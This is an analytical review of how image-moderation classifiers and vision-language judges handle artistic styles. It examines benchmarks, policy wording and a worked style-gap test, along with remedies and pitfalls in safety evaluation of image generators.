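*SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a moderation model that is meant to follow whatever policy its user writes. It was trained from open vision-language models and can return a label alone or with a short reason. In some training questions, the policy omitted the correct category, and the model was supposed to refuse to answer. This was meant to stop it from relying on memorised categories. In a small trial, removing these questions from training lowered accuracy only slightly, from 80.0% to 78.5%.

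The policies in the paper show how hard it is to write a clear rule about art. The policy for VisionHarm-C, a test set of 2,863 real and generated images, lists art showing an exposed person as normal and repeats the exemption under "Adult". But it has a separate class for sexual cartoons, so a painted nude is acceptable while a similar drawn one may not be. A Roy Lichtenstein nude, painted like a comic strip, could fit either description. The class for bare breasts has no exemption for art, so a Titian nude could be put in that class.

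The list of normal images also includes "Paintings, sculptures, etc", with no limit on what they show. Read literally, this entry permits a painting of a beheading, which the same policy bans under "Grotesque". A person would probably assume the entry means ordinary paintings, but a judge model could treat anything painted as normal.

Another policy in the paper bans explicit nudity and then bans nudity that lacks an educational or artistic context. The second entry implies an exemption for art that the first doesn't allow. Xu and colleagues probably gave this definition to the judges they tested on *UnsafeBench*, because it appears alongside definitions for health and spam, which none of their other test sets covers. Qu and colleagues had labelled the images in *UnsafeBench* regardless of artistic form. A judge that passed a painted nude because of its artistic context would therefore have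 been scored as missing an unsafe image, even though its reading of the instructions was reasonable.

The results on *UnsafeBench* were:

| Judge | Accuracy | False positive rate | Implied recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVision | 79.3% | 16.3% | about 73% |
| GPT-4o | 75.9% | 6.9% | about 50% |
| LLaVAGuard | 71.5% | 15.8% | about 52% |
| InternVL2.5 | 70.8% | 39.1% | about 86% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 62.1% | 35.5% | about 58% |

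The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that 40% of the test images were unsafe, as in the full benchmark. InternVL2.5, a general-purpose model, probably caught the most unsafe images, but it also flagged 39% of the safe ones. GPT-4o flagged few safe images but missed about half of the unsafe ones. Its F1 of 0.61 is lower than the 0.71 that the older GPT-4V averaged in Qu and colleagues' tests, though the instructions differed.

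These figures mix photographs with art, so they can't show a gap between the two. The paper's most relevant evidence is a single nude artwork, on which SafeVision followed two opposite policies while GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 did not. This is encouraging, but one image can't show how often SafeVision would succeed.

SafeVision's training images may also have been unusually easy to judge. Xu and colleagues collected them from the web and kept an image only if four vision-language models all agreed that it belonged to its category. If such models disagree more about painted violence than about photographed violence, this filter would have removed many of the paintings most useful for training SafeVision. The same procedure produced the test images for VisionHarm-T, the paper's larger dataset. SafeVision chose the correct category for 92.0% of those images, compared with 71.4% on *UnsafeBench*.

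### When the policy changes

An exemption for art is useful only if adding or removing it changes the judge's verdict. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark called SafeEditBench to test how well judges adapt to different policies. They took unsafe images from an existing dataset and used an image editor to remove the unsafe part, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled both versions under five policies, from L1, which permits everything, to L5, which bans even a kiss. The benchmark is small, though the paper gives its size inconsistently, as both 128 images and 62 pairs.

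The researchers trained copies of the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on labels from a single policy and tested each copy under all five. The scores below are accuracy for L1, where every image is safe, and F1 as a percentage for the others:

| Trained on | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No single policy | 47 | 21 | 37 | 71 | 70 |
| L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L4 | 63 | 15 | 41 | 74 | 58 |
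| L5 | 41 | 19 | 41 | 73 | 84 |

Piao and colleagues conclude that the judges overfit their training policy. The L1 result is dramatic but unsurprising, since a model that sees only the label "safe" will learn to answer "safe". Training on L4 is better evidence, because it lowered the score on L5 by 12 points. Training on L5, however, slightly improved the scores on L3 and L4, and the drops they call severe were only about 7 points on L1 and 1 point on L2.

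Results for an existing judge, QwenGuard-7B, support their conclusion more strongly. It scored 85 on the benchmark that goes with its training data but only 33 on SafeEditBench, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 49 without the safety training. In one example, QwenGuard flagged a photograph of a gun in a museum even though the policy allowed guns in historical and educational displays. It also answered a multiple-choice question about traffic with a safety verdict. A judge like this might well ignore an exemption for art, which requires the same kind of reading as the exemption for museum displays.

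A fairly high score under a strict policy such as L5 may mean only that the model flags a lot of images. About 59% of the images are unsafe under L5, so a judge that flagged everything would get an F1 of 74. None of the 11 models in the paper's main comparison did better than that.

None of these tests varied the artistic style, but they suggest that a judge could mishandle art even if it recognises everything in a painting. A judge trained on labels that exempt artworks might keep exempting them after its user has removed the exemption from the policy. Similarly, a judge trained to block all nudity might keep blocking nude artworks for a museum whose policy allows them.

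Piao and colleagues also trained their own judge, SafeGuard-VL, and tested it on *UnsafeBench* with OpenAI's content policy as the instruction. That policy fits the labels better than one that implies an exemption. SafeGuard-VL reached an F1 of 0.89 on sexual content, versus 0.79 for Stable Diffusion's filter. An F1 of 0.89 requires a recall of at least 80%, so SafeGuard-VL caught most of the unsafe sexual images, including any that were easy for older filters.

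It is less clear whether SafeGuard-VL caught the painted ones. In Qu and colleagues' error analysis, the clusters centred on artistic nudes contained 99 missed images, about one in seven of the unsafe sexual images in the benchmark. SafeGuard-VL could have missed all 99 and still scored 0.89 if it made few other mistakes. Its F1 on hate was only 0.51, and an exemption for art would be a less plausible excuse there. That score is higher than those of the other models in the comparison, but far too low to suggest that newer judges have solved the problem.

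### Noticing the unsafe detail

A judge can also fail before it applies the policy, by overlooking the detail that matters. In a painting, that detail may be a wound or a symbol rendered in a few loose strokes. *SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues, 2025) measured how well judges notice policy-breaking details in 1,510 pairs of images. In each pair, one image breaks a written policy, and the other is an edited copy without the offending feature.

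To make the pairs, a language model wrote an instruction for each edit, an image editor carried it out, and another model answered yes-or-no questions about what should have changed and what should have stayed the same. About 72% of the edits failed this check, and people rejected 23% of the rest. These checks make it more likely that a difference in verdict between the two images in a pair comes from the unsafe feature rather than an accidental change elsewhere.

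The judges then received each image separately, along with the policy. Helbling and colleagues report that no model exceeded 76% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The highest figure in their main table is 73.0%:

| Judge | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 73.0% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 67.0% | 47.0% |
| QwenVL (3B) | 69.9% | 61.7% |
| QwenVL (7B) | 63.2% | 37.0% |
| InternVL3 (8B) | 64.3% | 37.1% |
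| InternVL3 (14B) | 57.9% | 20.9% |
| LLaVA 1.5 (7B) | 67.1% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o | 63.1% | 39.2% |

The numbers in brackets give each model's size in billions of parameters. In all three families with two sizes, the larger model caught fewer unsafe images. The larger models' precision was about the same as the smaller models' or higher, so they may recognize unsafe content just as well but have a higher threshold for labeling an image unsafe. The misses still matter to someone who wants to block unsafe images.

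The most common error was to call both images in a pair safe. LLaVA 1.5, which uses CLIP to process images, made more errors on pairs whose CLIP embeddings were more alike. This supports the worry that a judge inherits its encoder's weaknesses. A language model can't apply a policy to a detail that is barely present in the embedding. If CLIP represents a painted wound less distinctly than a photographed one, a clearer policy won't help the judge much with the painting.

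But that condition has not been established. The two images in a pair differ in content and are meant to share a style, so comparing them can't show whether a judge does worse on one style than another. A judge that did equally badly on paintings and photographs could get every score in the table.

### Commercial moderation of generated images

Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, came closer to measuring the effect of style. They tested Google's ShieldGemma, OpenAI's moderation model and Amazon Rekognition on images from five open generators. The prompts were news captions, some unchanged and some rewritten to request harmful content. Eight people rated 1,500 of the images, with at least four ratings each. Even mildly harmful images counted as unsafe.

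| Content | ShieldGemma | OpenAI | Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10% / 20% | 98% / 30% | 65% / 71% |
| Violence | 59% / 37% | 93% / 69% | 94% / 63% |
| Self-harm | 9% / 59% | 93% / 15% | 18% / 65% |
| Hate | 22% / 56% | 4% / 4% | 100% / 7% |
| Stereotypes | 10% / 32% | 5% / 8% | 0% / 0% |

Each cell gives precision, then recall. The researchers summarise the results as high precision and low recall. That fits OpenAI's model on sexual content and self-harm, but not ShieldGemma, whose flags for sexual content were wrong nine times in ten, or Rekognition, which caught 71% of the sexual images. The OpenAI and ShieldGemma figures for hate and stereotypes mean little, because the researchers found no specific category for either in those models, so they used the highest score from any category.

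Some of the misses reflect a strict definition of "unsafe". A clothed person in a suggestive pose could count as mildly sexual, and a company may not want to block that. When the researchers treated mild images as safe, the OpenAI model's recall rose from 30% to 44% on sexual content and from 69% to 78% on violence. Its threshold also seems high for this test. The model would score a random sexual image higher than a random safe one about 92% of the time, so a lower threshold should catch many more sexual images without flagging everything.

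The raters also judged how realistic each image looked. They were told to mark an image "N/A" if it was clearly stylised, like a cartoon or a poster, or if they couldn't meaningfully judge its plausibility. The published tables split recall only by type of harm, but the researchers could use these ratings to compare recall on art with recall on photographs. The comparison would be somewhat rough because raters agreed only moderately on realism, and the "N/A" label doesn't separate cartoons from pictures that were hard to assess for other reasons.

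The tables do allow a cruder comparison between generators. For prompts that requested gore, the shares of images that people rated violent and that two of the services flagged as violent were:

| Generator | Rated violent by people | Flagged by OpenAI | Flagged by Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AbsoluteReality | 84% | 20% | 61% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 98% | 33% | 77% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 94% | 54% | 69% |
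| SDXL | 74% | 58% | 56% |
| Juggernaut-XL | 96% | 77% | 76% |

People rated 50 images per generator, while the flags come from a larger set. Both services were usually right when they flagged violence, so dividing the share of images they flagged by the share that people rated violent gives a rough estimate of recall. This estimate ranges from about 23% on AbsoluteReality to 80% on Juggernaut-XL for the OpenAI model, and from about 73% to 79% for Rekognition.

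The OpenAI model did worst on images from AbsoluteReality and Stable Diffusion 3.5, which at first seems to show that it has trouble with less realistic styles. Raters judged about 75% of the harmful images from AbsoluteReality to be unrealistic, and only 1.7% of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5 to be clearly realistic.

The pattern isn't consistent, however. For prompts that requested self-harm, people rated 86% of the Stable Diffusion 3.5 images violent and the OpenAI model flagged 73%, which implies a recall of roughly 85%. FLUX.1-dev also produced the largest share of clearly realistic harmful images, yet the OpenAI model did worse on its gore than on Juggernaut-XL's. And an unrealistic image doesn't have to look like art, because a failed photograph with distorted hands also counts as unrealistic. The comparison is better evidence that a service's recall can depend heavily on the generator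 than that it depends on style.

Giakoumoglou and colleagues suggest that the services struggle because their developers trained them mainly on real images. That is plausible, but they did not test the services on real harmful images, so they can't tell whether the generated ones were harder to classify.

### Changing how a picture looks

Tests that keep the content and change the appearance are more relevant to style. Xu and colleagues altered the look of their test images in three simple ways and report that SafeVision's accuracy stayed above 90%, compared with 92.0% on the originals. That seems better than the results of the July 2026 audit by Alecci and colleagues, in which simple changes in appearance sometimes led commercial services to classify an image differently.

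The two results don't necessarily conflict. Unlike the audit's figures, SafeVision's accuracy includes safe images, so it could stay high even if a few more unsafe ones got through. The tests also used different systems, images and strengths of change. Neither test included artistic styles. Turning a photograph into a painting or drawing can replace texture, outlines and fine detail at once, so a moderation model that handles the simpler changes might still fail on art.

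## How to measure and reduce the style gap

No published test shows how much style affects any particular filter, but the filter's owner can measure this. The owner knows which rule the filter is meant to enforce and can see both its scores and what users request. The owner also needs a set of pictures that differ in style but not in content.

### A matched test

Before running the filter, its owner should decide whether the rule covers art and whether "adults only" counts as unsafe. Hate symbols are a good first category to test because exemptions for art rarely cover pictures that promote them.

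The owner then collects unsafe photographs, including ones the filter misses, which Qu and colleagues left out of their oil-painting experiment. An image editor remakes each photograph twice at the same strength, once in an artistic style and once as a photograph. The photographic version serves as the control.

People who don't know the filter's verdicts check whether each version still shows what made the original unsafe. They should see each version before the original, because someone who has just looked at a photo of a wound may see one in a smear of red paint. If either version no longer shows the unsafe content, the owner drops the whole scene and records why, since dropped scenes limit what the test covers.

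The set also needs safe artworks, or a filter that blocked all art would get a perfect score. Some should closely resemble the unsafe ones, such as a painted street with plain red banners instead of ones with swastikas. SafetyPairs, which matches each unsafe picture with an edited safe copy, is a good model for these. Ordinary art is also useful because it gives a false positive rate closer to what users would experience. *Stylebreeder* (Zheng, Simsar and colleagues, 2024) provides 6.8 million images for unrestricted use, collected from Artbreeder, a site where people make art with image generators. An automatic detector produced its safety scores, so people would have to relabel any sample.

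The owner should report results separately for each style and type of harm. *Exploring the Robustness of AI-Driven Tools in Digital Forensics* (2024) describes a forensic tool that missed manga nudity that people recognised, yet flagged a surprising number of pictures of clothes with nudes painted on them. A single accuracy figure would have hidden both problems. The owner may want to keep the breakdown by style private, though, because people could use it to learn which styles get past the filter.

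### Limits on the test images

Many of the test images are harmful. Qu and colleagues share their dataset only on request and only for research, and they labelled the images themselves so that nobody else had to look at them. Their ethics board did not object as long as the labellers saw nothing illegal to view or own, such as child sexual abuse material. They say the dataset contains no such material.

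Nobody should generate child sexual abuse material to test a filter, in any style. Making it is a serious crime in many countries, usually even when the developer means well. The matched test therefore can't cover this category, and sexualised pictures of childlike characters are not an acceptable substitute. Collecting existing images can also bring in abuse material, as it did in NudeNet's dataset, so an owner needs legal advice and a reporting procedure before starting.

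Tests for intimate images should use invented adults or adults who have agreed to this use. If a commercial generator's terms forbid violent or sexual test images, the owner needs written permission or a model it may lawfully run for this purpose.

### A worked example

Suppose that 400 pairs survive the checks, with these invented results:

| | Stylised version caught | Stylised version missed | Total |
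|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph caught | 280 | 80 | 360 |
| Photograph missed | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 300 | 100 | 400 |

Recall is 90% on the photographs and 75% on the stylised versions, a style gap of 15 percentage points. To see whether chance could explain it, the owner can use McNemar's test, which considers only the pairs where the filter gave different verdicts. If style made no difference, about half of those 100 pairs should be caught only as photographs and half only as art. The actual split is b = 80 and c = 20, so the statistic is

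(b − c)² / (b + c) = 60² / 100 = 36.

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 36 or more less than once in 100 million. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 10 to 20 points.

The control may show the owner that style explains only part of the 15-point gap. If the filter catches 340 of the 400 photographic re-renderings, or 85%, then editing accounts for 5 points and style for the other 10.

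Results for a single category are much less certain. With 40 pairs about hate symbols and the same proportions, the filter would catch only the photograph in 8 pairs and only the artwork in 2. The statistic would be 3.6, just below the 3.84 threshold, and the interval would run from about 0 to 30 points. An owner who spreads 400 pairs over ten categories will measure the overall gap fairly well but learn little about each category. Adding new scenes to each category, rather than more paintings of the same scenes, would reduce this uncertainty.

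The simplest remedy is a lower threshold for art. Suppose this restores recall to 90% but raises the false positive rate on safe art from 8% to 20%. For 100,000 artworks, of which 1% are unsafe, the results are:

| | Old threshold | Lower threshold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, blocked | 750 | 900 | +150 |
| Unsafe, passed | 250 | 100 | −150 |
| Safe, blocked | 7,920 | 19,800 | +11,880 |

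The filter wrongly blocks about 79 more artworks for each extra unsafe one it catches. If 10% of the artworks were unsafe, that number would fall to about 7, so the owner needs to know how common unsafe art is before choosing a threshold. The choice also depends on the kind of harm. Blocking 79 harmless pictures probably isn't worth it to stop one gory painting, but it might be to stop a sexual image of a real person who didn't consent.

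A separate threshold also requires the system to recognise art, and a painting that it mistakes for a photograph would still face the old threshold. More fundamentally, moving the threshold doesn't make the filter any better at telling safe art from unsafe art. Other remedies might, but the evidence that they work on stylised images is thin:

| Remedy | Evidence on stylised images |
|---|---|
| Training on generated images | Mixed in with other images, no separate score |
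| Policy text about art | One artwork judged under two opposite policies |
| Checking the source photograph | None |
| Removing content from the generator | Probably mixed in, no separate score |
| Detection during generation | Probably mixed in, no separate score |
| Human review | Labellers judged mixed images, no separate score |

### Better training and clearer policies

Qu and colleagues built PerspectiveVision to address the weaknesses they found in existing classifiers. They fine-tuned LLaVA on 80% of their own dataset, which includes many generated images, and kept the rest for testing. Each training example paired an image with a list of forbidden categories, and the model had to classify the image as safe or unsafe and identify the category if it was unsafe.

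They also reused unsafe images with lists that left out the relevant category, and changed the correct answer to "safe" to teach the model to follow the list it was given. A developer could use the same method for art by labelling the same painting unsafe under a policy that covers art and safe under a policy that exempts art.

On the held-out part of the dataset, PerspectiveVision reached an F1 of 0.844, compared with 0.717 for GPT-4V. The researchers then tested both on five outside datasets:

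| Test images | PerspectiveVision | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|
| SMID's moral photographs | 0.557 | 0.532 |
| MultiHeaded's generated images | 0.675 | 0.577 |
| NudeNet's dataset | 0.986 | 0.991 |
| Self-harm | 0.948 | 0.924 |
| Violent behaviour | 0.908 | 0.921 |
| Average as published | 0.836 | 0.830 |
| Average of the five scores | 0.815 | 0.789 |

The published averages don't match the scores above them, but PerspectiveVision ranks first either way. Its largest lead is on the MultiHeaded images, the only outside set made by image generators, and Qu and colleagues attribute this to the generated images in its training data. That is plausible, but a version of CLIP they adapted with the same dataset scored only 0.500 on MultiHeaded, so the training images can't be the whole explanation.

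These scores don't show whether PerspectiveVision has a smaller style gap than older classifiers, because generated images may be photorealistic and an F1 of 0.675 could still mean many misses. Running PerspectiveVision on the oil paintings from the earlier experiment would test this, but the researchers don't seem to have done so.

The choice of training images matters as much as their number. Riccio and colleagues' classifiers probably learned to sort pictures by style when they were retrained on museum nudes. A developer can avoid this by including safe and unsafe examples in every style.

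Rewriting the policy is much easier for filters that use a vision-language judge. More explicit instructions raised GPT-4V's scores in Qu and colleagues' tests, but those scores cover all images together, so they don't show whether adding a sentence about art would help with paintings. The only direct evidence is SafeVision's single example of a nude artwork. A filter's owner can get better evidence by running the matched test twice, with and without the sentence about art.

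### Checking the photograph before it becomes art

Systems that turn a user's photograph into a drawing can avoid the style gap by checking the photograph first. *A Framework for Portrait Stylization with Skin-Tone Awareness and Nudity Identification* (Kim, Kim and Nam, 2024) describes such a check at Naver Webtoon, a South Korean comics company whose service redraws portraits in the style of its comics. The system runs LAION's detector on the uploaded photograph. A second model captions the photograph, and the system searches the caption for any of more than 100 sexual words.

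The researchers tested the check on 12,252 real photographs of people. LAION's detector alone caught 98.6% of images with nudity, and adding the captions raised this to 99.3%, which halved the misses. The captions alone caught only 58.2%, so they are useful mainly as a backup. The company says people have made over 2 million images with the service and that it knows of no threatening incidents, though it might not hear about every miss.

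The filter in this design checks only the uploaded photograph, and the researchers did not test it on drawings. This is sensible as long as the drawing shows only what the photograph showed. The filter can't catch anything the image model adds, and it doesn't cover requests typed without a photograph. A service that accepts written instructions as well as photographs would still need an output filter.

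### Changing or monitoring the generator

A filter can't miss content that the generator can't produce. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) retrains the image model to remove a concept such as nudity. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) leaves the model unchanged but steers each picture away from unsafe concepts as it forms. SafeGen alters the layers that relate parts of a picture to one another to suppress explicit regions whatever the prompt.

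Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplined Diffusion*, compared these with a method of their own. It compares a prompt with groups of known harmful and harmless prompts. If the prompt seems harmful, the system generates the picture but blurs the regions that contribute most to the harmful content. On 931 prompts related to nudity, the defences removed these shares of the exposed body parts that NudeNet had counted in the undefended model's pictures:

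| Defence | Body parts removed |
|---|---|
| Disciplined Diffusion | 96.7% |
| SafeGen | 92.7% |
| SLD, strongest setting | 82.6% |
| Stable Diffusion's output filter | 74.7% |
| ESD | 63.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, trained on filtered data | 47.5% |
| SLD, weakest setting | 12.1% |

The prompts came from I2P, a set selected from the Lexica gallery, so some of the pictures were probably stylised. Zhang and colleagues don't seem to report those separately. A model may have learned to draw nudity in several ways, and a defence tested mostly on one may leave the others intact, though removing a concept could in principle work in every style at once.

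Another approach is to detect harmful content while the picture is forming. Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it gradually. At each step, the model predicts what part of the unfinished picture is noise, and the prompt influences that prediction. In *Seeing It Before It Happens*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to recognise harmful requests from the prediction at step 5 of 50, early enough to stop generation.

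Its average accuracy was 92.45%, compared with 53% to 65% for seven filters that check the text of the request. It did slightly better on prompts that others had disguised to get past filters (93.94%) than on ordinary harmful prompts (90.96%). However, at the threshold that caught 95% of harmful prompts, it wrongly flagged 16.78% of harmless ones on average, and 26.12% in the test with ordinary prompts, which is higher than the 20% in the worked example.

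The choice of prompts makes the results hard to apply to art. The harmful prompts came from I2P, while the harmless ones were captions of COCO photographs, which mostly show everyday scenes. People who use image generators often name a medium or an artist, as Zheng and colleagues found on Artbreeder, but someone captioning a photograph has no reason to. The network may therefore have learned partly to distinguish requests for art from descriptions of photographs. If so, it would flag harmless art and look more accurate in this test than it is. A fair test would include harmless requests with the same style modifiers as the harmful ones.

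Yang and colleagues' method was similarly accurate on three versions of Stable Diffusion, but the newest was 2.1, which is old by 2026. The method also needs access to the model's internal predictions, so a company that buys image generation from someone else can't add it.

### Sending doubtful pictures to people

Human review could reduce the number of safe artworks that a lower threshold wrongly blocks. In the worked example, 12,030 artworks score between the old threshold and the new one, including 150 unsafe ones. The owner could send these artworks to reviewers instead of blocking them all, which would take about 33 hours at ten seconds per picture. If the reviewers judge 90% of both the safe and the unsafe pictures correctly, they catch 135 of the 150 unsafe ones and wrongly block 1,188 safe artworks instead of all 11,880.

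Ninety percent may be optimistic for art, since even Qu and colleagues' labellers agreed only moderately, according to their preprint. Reviewers with less training and a vague rule about art would probably agree less often. Review also suits a social network, which can hold a doubtful post for an hour, better than an image generator, whose users expect a picture within seconds. A generator's owner might instead use reviewers to handle appeals and check a random sample of the pictures the filter passed.

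### How style can distort safety research

Researchers who develop safer generators often use NudeNet, Q16 or both to count unsafe images. Cost is one reason, since Qu and colleagues spent about $20 and 50 minutes classifying 1,000 images with GPT-4V. But in their benchmark, NudeNet and Q16 together reached an F1 of only 0.665 on the categories the two cover.

If such a classifier has a style gap, it will undercount unsafe art. With the recall rates from the worked example, it would count 900 of 1,000 unsafe photographs but only 750 of 1,000 unsafe artworks. A defence that turned every photograph into a painting, without removing anything unsafe, would seem to cut unsafe output by 17%.

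The risk is greater when a developer uses the same classifier to guide the generator and to score it. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) calls this use of NudeNet circular and adds LLaVA and GPT-4o as independent judges. A generator guided towards lower NudeNet scores might achieve them partly by making its pictures look less photographic, and scoring with NudeNet alone could not reveal this.

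There is good evidence that NudeNet misses a lot of nudity in general. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, tested it and Q16 on three sources of images:

| Source | NudeNet's recall | Q16's recall |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet's own dataset | 49.9% | 38.7% |
| Web images from LAION | 51.1% | 23.3% |
| Images from Stable Diffusion | 56.9% | 5.8% |

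Nearly every image that NudeNet flagged showed nudity, so 100 flagged images from Stable Diffusion would imply about 175 that do. NudeNet also missed clear cases. It found an exposed body part in only 58% to 73% of the obvious examples of nudity that the researchers selected by hand, depending on the source. Q16's 5.8% is weaker evidence about style, because Qu and colleagues did not consider Q16 a detector of sexual content.

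Other studies find that NudeNet overcounts. *TEA* (2026) reports that NudeNet flagged 67.9% of one set of images from the generator FLUX.1-dev, while LLaVAGuard flagged only 11.5%. LLaVAGuard's figure may be too low, given its many misses in SafeVision's tests. But after the researchers removed nudity from the generator, the pictures NudeNet still flagged showed clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs, which are not nudity. *VisualErase* (2026) also concludes that counting every NudeNet detection overestimates explicit content.

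These findings are compatible. Liu and colleagues counted six explicit body parts in a test set that contained a lot of nudity. *SHIFT* (2026) counts nine, including exposed feet, armpits and bellies, so a picture of a barefoot person can count as inappropriate. False alarms also make up a larger share of the flags once a defence has removed most of the real nudity.

Studies that use NudeNet also set different thresholds. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) uses 0.45, *SHIFT* uses 0.6, and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 to reduce false positives. Their counts are therefore not comparable.

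Comparisons within a study are safer. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) scored violence with both Q16 and GPT-4o across various models and settings, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.943. Two judges can agree this closely about which defence works better even if both miss many unsafe pictures. But they could also both be less accurate on art, and their agreement wouldn't reveal it. A low count can also mislead because, as *Example-Based Spatial Guidance* notes, a defence that ruins its pictures gets few flags too.

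None of these studies reports NudeNet's or Q16's recall separately for photographs and art. The claim that research undercounts unsafe stylised images in particular is therefore an inference, mainly from Qu and colleagues' small oil-painting experiment. The same uncertainty affects comparisons between whole datasets. Zheng and colleagues used an automatic detector to compare how much sexual content their art-heavy collection and others contain. If that detector has a style gap, their collection would look safer than it is.

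Some researchers now also use vision-language judges. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) uses one as its main measure because NudeNet has limits on generated images. *CGCE* (2025) adds GPT-4o mini because NudeNet's fixed list of body parts may not match what people consider unsafe. These judges may handle art better, but that also needs testing.

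Researchers can correct the count more reliably by having people label a random sample of the images that the classifier passed, separately for photographs and art. Suppose a classifier passes 900 artworks and people find 5 unsafe ones in a random sample of 100. The classifier has then missed about 45 unsafe artworks, which the researchers can add to their count.
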